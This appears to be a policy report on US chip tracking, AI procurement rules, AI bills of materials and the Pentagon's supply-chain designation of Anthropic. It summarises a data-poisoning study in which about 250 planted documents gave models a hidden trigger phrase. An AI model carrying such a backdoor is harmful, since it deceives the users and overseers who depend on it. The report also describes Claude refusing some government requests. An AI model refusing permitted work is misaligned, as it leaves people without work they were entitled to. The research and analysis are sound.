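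The software became part of a service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia reportedly first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that they must use the service so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips when Commerce audits them.

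Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia will also continue to inspect sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply. Smugglers who already have chips are the least likely to enroll them.

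The Chip Security Act would give the government a role in these checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after the Supermicro indictment. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House select committee on China says the bill would require Commerce to implement location verification and would require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

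The duty may be lighter than that description suggests. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require companies to build tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and that existing security practices could satisfy it. Commerce would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised moves and changes of user, and could waive some requirements that threatened American competitiveness. A company might therefore comply through better paperwork and inspections, without any signal from the chip.

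Senators put the bill in their version of the annual defence authorisation act. As of November, the administration had given lawmakers comments on this and two other chip bills but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package. This greatly increased their chances, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the package.

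### Would tracking make chips less secure?

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor, a hidden way into a secure system. Nvidia denies it. TRT World reports that security specialists think a chip can prove its location without weakening its security or exposing its owner's confidential data.

The security risk of a chip-tracking feature depends on what else the feature can do. Signing a number to help check a chip's location does not require access to a customer's model or files. A remote shutdown command would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who learned how to send it could disable a data centre. Even simple tracking creates some risk, because its software could contain flaws and a thief who broke into the tracking servers could learn where thousands of valuable chips are.

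Making the feature easier to trust can also make it easier to evade, because customers can inspect software they install themselves but can also remove it. Code built into the chip is harder to remove, but also harder for customers to check. Nvidia has chosen software that customers install, so if a cloud company switches it off, Nvidia's main leverage is refusing to sell that company more chips.

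## What government contracts require of AI suppliers

A government that buys AI can write a duty to disclose, test or protect something into a contract, and the supplier takes on that duty by signing. The government has this leverage because companies want to sell to it, much as Nvidia can make cloud companies enrol in its tracking service because they want its chips.

### How a contract term regulates

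An agency can set contract terms for AI suppliers without a new statute, because Congress has already given it the power to buy things and set terms. If a supplier breaks a term, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or, in serious cases, bar the company from federal contracts for some years. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that lies about its compliance in order to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. The lie must concern a "material" term, meaning one whose breach would have mattered to the decision to pay.

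The company that signs with the government, the prime contractor, often sells a product that relies on other companies' models and data centres. Agencies reach those companies through flow-down clauses, which require the prime contractor to put the same duties into its agreements with subcontractors. This works only if every company in the chain has an agreement with the next. The developer of an open-weight model may have made no commitments to the contractor, since anyone can download the model without negotiating.

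Contract terms can also benefit customers outside government. If a developer sells everyone the same product, a safeguard that an agency demanded protects those customers too. Documentation is the easiest to reuse, because a developer can send the same file to other buyers. Rules on hosting and data carry over less, since some developers run separate versions for government. Anthropic's 2025 deal with the government, for example, covered both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

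The government may not be free to deliberately extend its requirements to a supplier's other users. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can define the programme it pays for but cannot use the money to control what a recipient says outside it. An agency can therefore specify how its own chatbot should answer political questions, but it would have more trouble defending a contract that dictated how the company's chatbot answers everyone else.

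### The two White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda on how federal agencies should buy AI. The law-journal article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures. Purchasing officers need these procedures because the principle that AI should be trustworthy does not specify what to ask a vendor for.

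In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the first of its two current memoranda on buying AI. The memorandum directs agencies to settle who owns the data and the software, to avoid dependence on a single vendor, and to buy American AI as far as the law allows. Contracts must also forbid suppliers from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. These rules apply to purchases advertised since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts extended after that date.

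M-25-22 focuses more on protecting the government's data than on learning what suppliers do. Agencies must consider whether to make contractors disclose when they use AI to carry out other work, but they can decide not to. The memorandum exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and it doesn't cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

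The second memorandum, M-26-04, demands more information. It carries out the July 2025 executive order on language models, under which models bought by agencies must be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- the policy on acceptable and unacceptable uses;
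- a model, system or data card, a document that usually summarises the training process, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Large developers already publish most of this, so an agency learns little from the minimum that it could not find online. If the planned use justifies it, an agency can also ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the results of bias tests, and information about any training that took place abroad. It can ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which could include the EU's AI Act. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

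Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of another product, and Vought concedes that what they can learn in those cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Agencies have to amend those contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable". However, OMB told agencies to label the disclosure terms as material, so a supplier that knowingly lies about its bias tests takes a real legal risk. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

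### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has written terms that bind suppliers directly. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. This let GSA use the clause before completing formal rulemaking, which it says will follow, and GSA could withdraw the clause just as easily.

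The drafts became much narrower over those seven months. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Contractors would have had to identify any AI system they used to perform the contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft would also have banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

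GSA dropped that ban in June but still wanted the duties to reach the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this included developers and operators who might not be party to the government's contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

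GSA largely adopted Andrews's principle. The final clause applies only if the government is buying a product that has a language model as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of that model. Duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle this data. A developer that only publishes its model's weights does not handle the data, so it seems to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor.

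The treatment of open models is still unclear. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign ownership and control for a "fully open" model, one whose weights, training code and training data are all public. Open-weight models do not get this exception. If their developers are not subcontractors, the purpose of withholding the exception is unclear, unless GSA wants contractors themselves to investigate those developers.

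MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must disclose whether anyone modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. They must also tell the contracting officer about changes and failures by fixed deadlines. Most of the deadlines below are from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and the seven-day deadline is from Will.

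| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds or replaces a language model | 30 days in advance |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the announcement |
| A change materially weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful or more biased | 7 days |
| The contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause | 72 hours |
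| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery |

A contractor can report that a safeguard has been weakened only if it knows about the change. If it uses the model through a developer's interface, it may not notice until the answers get worse. As Legal 500 points out, contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the model, so they need their own agreements requiring developers to tell them about such changes.

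The government can test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time, without relying on the contractor's reports. The clause also overrides a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict with it. An agency may therefore receive a developer's acceptable-use policy under M-26-04 and then buy the model under a clause that overrides parts of it. The Defense Department's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models led to an open dispute over such policies.

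### Defence contracts

The OMB memoranda do not apply to national security systems, so Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts to ask for separate security terms. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks such as insider threats, tampering, poisoned training data and stolen models, and build on the department's existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. Another section requires a department-wide policy on AI security, and the act restricts some named Chinese models.

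Under Section 1513, suppliers will have to disclose information only when the department puts the framework into its contracts. The act left most of the detail to the department. The authorisation act for 2027 was still before Congress in early December.

The Defense Department has separately proposed to make 38,000 contractors disclose foreign ownership. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports complaints that this could delay purchases and that the exception for commercial contractors is unclear. Much of the AI the government buys is a standard commercial product, so the wording of the exception could decide whether the rule applies to AI developers.

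### A European comparison

Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A city that buys software to rank applicants for social housing can attach the full version to its contract. The supplier then has to provide technical documentation and instructions, manage risks, keep records and help the city explain the system's decisions to the people affected.

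The full version of the European clauses follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Buyers can use the clauses before those requirements apply, or for systems classed as lower risk under the Act, but much of the content comes from a general law. The United States has no such law, so the contract has to create the duty. The European clauses focus on people a decision may harm, while GSA's clause is mainly about government data and foreign control.

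That difference may shrink. The Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog. European buyers would then also use contracts to limit foreign influence, which would affect American cloud companies, among other suppliers.

### How much leverage does money give?

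In June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if the department had ordered the maximum within a year, the contract would have come to:

$200 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.3 per cent of annualised revenue

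At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 27 hours. Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so it is not what the company earned in the past twelve months. But even if the figure were ten times too high, the contract would equal only about 3 per cent of annual revenue. The $200 million is also a ceiling, the most the government may spend. When the department announced OpenAI's award, it had committed about $2 million of the $200 million.

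The ceiling was a larger share of revenue when the companies signed. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, and the ceiling equalled about 4 per cent of that. Government spending on AI would have had to grow thirteenfold in a year to keep pace with Anthropic's revenue.

Other deals suggest that developers want government customers for reasons besides immediate income. In an August 2025 agreement, Anthropic offered its models to all three branches of the federal government for $1. ExecutiveGov reports that GSA has since negotiated discounts of 40 per cent on Anthropic's usage-based prices and 50 per cent on OpenAI's. A company that charges $1 may hope for larger sales later, or for the reputation that comes with government use. Either motive gives an agency some influence over the company, but a low price leaves the agency less money to withhold.

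The government has much more leverage over companies in the middle of the supply chain. Booz Allen Hamilton, which builds and runs systems for agencies, earns almost all its revenue from the US government, so it can hardly refuse GSA's terms. But it cannot force a frontier developer to reveal how a model changed. If the developer declines, the contractor has to find another model or risk breaking its own contract.

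GSA's revisions are consistent with weak leverage over developers. It kept duties that are easy for developers to meet, such as giving notice of a new model, and dropped the ban on foreign components. The June draft would have required contractors to ensure that models were neutral and free of ideological dogma, while the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make them accurate and objective. Weak leverage is not the only possible explanation, since a ban on all foreign components might have been impossible to meet at any price. Still, purchasing terms seem better suited to obtaining documents than to changing how a company trains its models.

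### The AI bill of materials

An agency can use those documents when something goes wrong only if it knows which products contain which models. Software buyers faced the same problem in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. Many organisations did not know which of their programs contained it.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021, promoted such lists for software sold to the government. That July the Commerce Department set out seven basic fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the list's author, and when the list was written.

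OMB has since loosened the duties that grew out of the order. In 2022 it required agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed secure practices, and let agencies ask for a bill of materials. It withdrew that policy in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and can still ask for a bill of materials by contract. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, will require manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials for most products with digital elements from December 2027.

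An AI bill of materials adds what an ordinary software list leaves out, above all the model and the data behind it. The main parts are:

| Part | What it records | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, version, supplier, licence, and a digital fingerprint of the file | Model developer |
| Ancestry | The base model, and any fine-tuning or compression | Whoever modified the model |
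| Data | Datasets used for training and testing, and their sources | Model developer; whoever fine-tuned it |
| Properties | Type of model, inputs and outputs, test results, known limitations | Model developer |
| Software | Code libraries needed to run the model | Company that builds the product |
| Services | Models and databases that the product reaches over a network | Company that builds the product |

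CycloneDX, one of the two dominant formats, comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. It lists a model as a component and attaches a model card with fields for architecture, datasets, performance and limitations. A separate "pedigree" field can name the earlier models that the listed model was derived from.

SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, began as a way to record software licences. Version 3.0, published in 2024, added separate fields for AI models and datasets. It can record which datasets a model was trained on, so a program can search for every listed model that used a given dataset. The AI fields also cover energy use, safety risk and whether the training involved sensitive personal information.

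No single company can fill in the whole list. The developer describes the base model, the company that fine-tuned it records how, and the product's maker lists the code around it. Scanning tools can find software libraries automatically, but they cannot reliably determine a model's training data from its weights. Most of the AI fields are optional in both formats, so a supplier can deliver a valid file with almost nothing in it. An agency that wants particular fields has to name them in the contract.

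### What EU law makes developers tell their customers

The EU requires some of this information even without a government contract. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms building on those models documentation that covers at least the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. Providers must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how they selected it.

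The documentation must enable customers to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act, and providers must keep it up to date. Providers that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer customers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Trade secrets remain protected, so "type and origin" may mean a general description, such as web pages and licensed books, rather than a full list.

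The Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from providing this documentation, though an agency or company may need it most for these models. Published weights do not reveal the training data, and a small open-weight model can end up in hundreds of products. Lawmakers reasoned that such models are already fairly transparent, because to qualify for the exemption their developers must publish the architecture and usage information along with the weights.

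### Tracing a flaw through an agency's systems

Suppose researchers discover that a popular open-weight model reveals confidential documents when a user enters a certain sequence of words. A federal agency has 40 AI systems and wants to know which are affected.

To find out which base models it relies on, an agency can start with its public inventory of AI use cases, which National Law Review notes it must publish at least once a year. An entry may list an office's use of AI to summarise benefit applications but not the base model, so the inventory is mainly useful for working out whom to ask.

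The agency then searches its AI bills of materials for the flawed file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to those contents produces a different code, so the search finds exact copies, even renamed ones, but misses fine-tuned or compressed versions. To find those, the agency searches the ancestry fields. It also looks for models distilled from the flawed one, which may have learned similar behaviour.

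The result might look like this:

| What the records show | Systems |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the flawed model | 6 |
| Fine-tuned or compressed version | 5 |
| Different model trained on its outputs | 1 |
| Outside service whose base model the supplier has not named | 4 |
| No bill of materials | 9 |
| Complete bill of materials with no link to the flawed model | 15 |
| **Total** | **40** |

After an afternoon's work, the agency has 12 systems to test and is waiting for answers from 13 suppliers. It needs the tests because a system's ancestry only shows that it might have the flaw, and fine-tuning could have weakened the behaviour or left it unchanged. Without bills of materials, the agency would have had to investigate all 40 systems.

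Fixing the flaw takes longer, because the original developer can publish a corrected model but cannot change copies that others have downloaded. Each supplier must replace the model, repeat its own fine-tuning and retest the product, though it can block the dangerous input as a temporary measure. GSA's clause normally requires 30 days' notice when a supplier replaces the model, but it has separate rules for emergency changes.

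The agency's search also misses tools that contractors use internally. A consultancy may have used the flawed model while working on the agency's documents. The March draft of the GSA clause would have required it to disclose the tool, but the final clause does not normally apply to internal systems. The agency would know about this use only if it had asked for disclosure in that contract, as M-25-22 allows.

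### Where tracing stops

In this example, someone had already found the flaw and knew which model it came from. A bill of materials helps much less if the problem lies in a few of the millions of documents a developer collected from the internet.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how many malicious documents an attacker would need to poison a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a small number of these documents, which taught a model to produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. Without the phrase, the model behaved normally, so a routine test would probably not reveal the problem.

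The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, and about 250 were enough at every size tested. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contained about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned the fine-tuning data.

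The study has important limits. Producing nonsense is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and teaching a model to write subtly insecure code on command may take many more documents. The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Developers also filter their data and train models further before release, which could remove some hidden behaviour. An attacker must first get the documents into the training set, which is hard to guarantee. The experiment undermines the assumption that large training sets are safe because of their size, but it does not show that anyone can poison a commercial model with 250 web pages.

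A bill of materials could name the dataset and give its fingerprint. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the dataset since the developer recorded it, but it would not reveal poisoned documents that were already there. Listing the source of every document would produce a file with hundreds of millions of entries, and an inspector would still have to know which ones were malicious.

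If someone discovers a poisoned data source, an agency could use the data fields to find every model whose developer had recorded using it, much as it searched for the flawed base model. But many developers treat the details of their training data as a trade secret, and M-26-04 does not require agencies to ask for them. If the supplier has written only "publicly available web data", the agency cannot tell whether its model was trained on the poisoned pages.

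## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

An agency can ask a supplier to replace a flawed component, but if it distrusts the supplier itself, it can issue an exclusion order. The order bars the government from buying the supplier's products and bars contractors from using them in government work. For years the United States used such orders against companies that a foreign state might control. In March 2026 the Defense Department used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, an American company that would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department could do this.

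### Suppliers tied to foreign states

Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and sends suspicious ones to its maker. American officials feared that Russian law could force Kaspersky, a Moscow company, to share that access with the intelligence services. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Kaspersky could object in writing in the meantime. Congress then banned the products across the federal government. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the company's challenges. It accepted that Congress could act on the risk without proof that Kaspersky had helped Russian spies.

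Congress went further against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars agencies from buying these companies' equipment. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. A contractor can therefore become ineligible for government contracts because it uses Huawei routers in a warehouse that serves only private customers. Huawei sued, and a federal judge in Texas ruled for the government.

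Britain has ordered telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU list high-risk suppliers from countries that raise security concerns. Mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components from a listed supplier. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

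Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. The US Navy and NASA told staff not to use it, Texas and New York barred it from state devices, and Australia and Taiwan did the same for their governments. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent fund, High-Flyer.

DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. A copy of DeepSeek's open weights running on an American server need not send anything to China, so the main remaining worry is that the model learned hidden behaviour in training. A ban on the weights is also harder to enforce than a ban on the app, because a contractor's product may contain a fine-tuned copy under another name.

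### From finding to removal

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets any agency exclude a supplier under 41 U.S.C. 4713. The usual steps are:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer review a risk assessment and jointly recommend exclusion.
2. The agency tells the supplier about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the reasons for it. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
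3. The head of the agency considers milder measures, such as extra testing or running the product on an isolated network. To go ahead, he or she must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
4. The agency issues the order, which can cover one purchase or a whole class of them, and notifies Congress.
5. The agency removes the products it already uses, normally over several months so that staff can find replacements.
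6. Contractors check their own work for the supplier's products and certify what they find.
7. The supplier can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, he or she can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards.

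The Defense Department also has an older law of its own, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress first passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2011. Both laws require the written findings in step three and a notice to Congress. They differ in these respects:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
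| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
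| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required, with 30 days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

Both definitions use the word "maliciously", but only before "introduce unwanted function". The government can argue that Congress deliberately left it out before "manipulate", so a supplier with good intentions can still be a risk. A supplier can reply that judges normally read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those before it. On that reading, a list that begins with sabotage is about hidden attacks.

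### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic received a security clearance for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically because it could not see how the department used the model.

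In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which means that only the law limits what the military may do with a model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

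Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law would not settle the matter, because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It also thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later stated that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. He objected that a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that, and he described it as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

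On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

### The designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation online and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and hold defence contracts. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military as customers.

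The formal papers came afterwards. On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memorandum describing the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under both statutes. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

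Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under FASCSA. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in that ruling that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

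### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every point on 27 August. On free speech, the government had to show that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had not spoken publicly. Its lawyers said it acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. But they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation, in which case the refusal alone could not explain it. She gave more weight to the timing, one day after Amodei's public statement, and to Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Michael had also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press in his memorandum as a reason for the higher risk.

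She also found that the department should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the department's main fear rested on a technical mistake. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Each new version must pass tests by the department and its cloud providers before anyone uses it. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

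Lin also relied on Section 3252. She read it as a law against covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one, and his letters to Congress omitted the explanation the statute requires. The government admitted that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

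Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The FASCSA designation was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

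The government had by then dropped the claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. A developer can train its restrictions into a model, which may then refuse a task even if the contract permits it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He also cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

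The majority found no free speech violation because, in its view, the department had acted over a contract term that the department considered essential. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company object afterwards. According to Mondaq, the court accepted that the department had not followed the notice procedure in FASCSA but called this a harmless error.

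Henderson thought the majority had stretched a law against sabotage to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

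### How two courts could differ on the same facts

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Under the 2011 law, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", while under the 2018 law the D.C. Circuit only had to decide whether "any person" might "manipulate" the product. Courts usually assume that Congress means something different when it uses different words, so the 2018 law could cover a company that the 2011 law does not. Mondaq notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 and did not reject it.

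The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin examined the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the hostile language and imposed bans that no supply-chain statute allows. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one formal determination, and the department could give a narrower reason for it.

Neither point fully explains the constitutional disagreement, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. On that question, the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same events. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin treated this as a minor problem because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the fault. The D.C. Circuit majority counted refusals of government tasks as evidence of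 risk, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

They also disagreed about what a fair hearing would have achieved. The lack of notice mattered a lot if the danger was a remote switch, because Anthropic could have quickly disproved it. But explaining how deployment works could not have removed a danger that came from the way Anthropic trains its models.

### A model that might refuse

The best argument for the Pentagon is that nobody can list in advance everything a language model will refuse. If an air-defence system used Claude to sort radar signals and pass targets to an interceptor, Claude might treat a lawful order to fire as a violation because its developer trained it to avoid lethal autonomous action. The crew would have seconds to respond. Tests make such a failure less likely, but they cannot cover every situation, and the next model may behave differently. Katsas made this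 last point at the hearing, saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today".

If the government only stopped buying Claude directly, other contractors could still supply products that use it. An exclusion order covers those products too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

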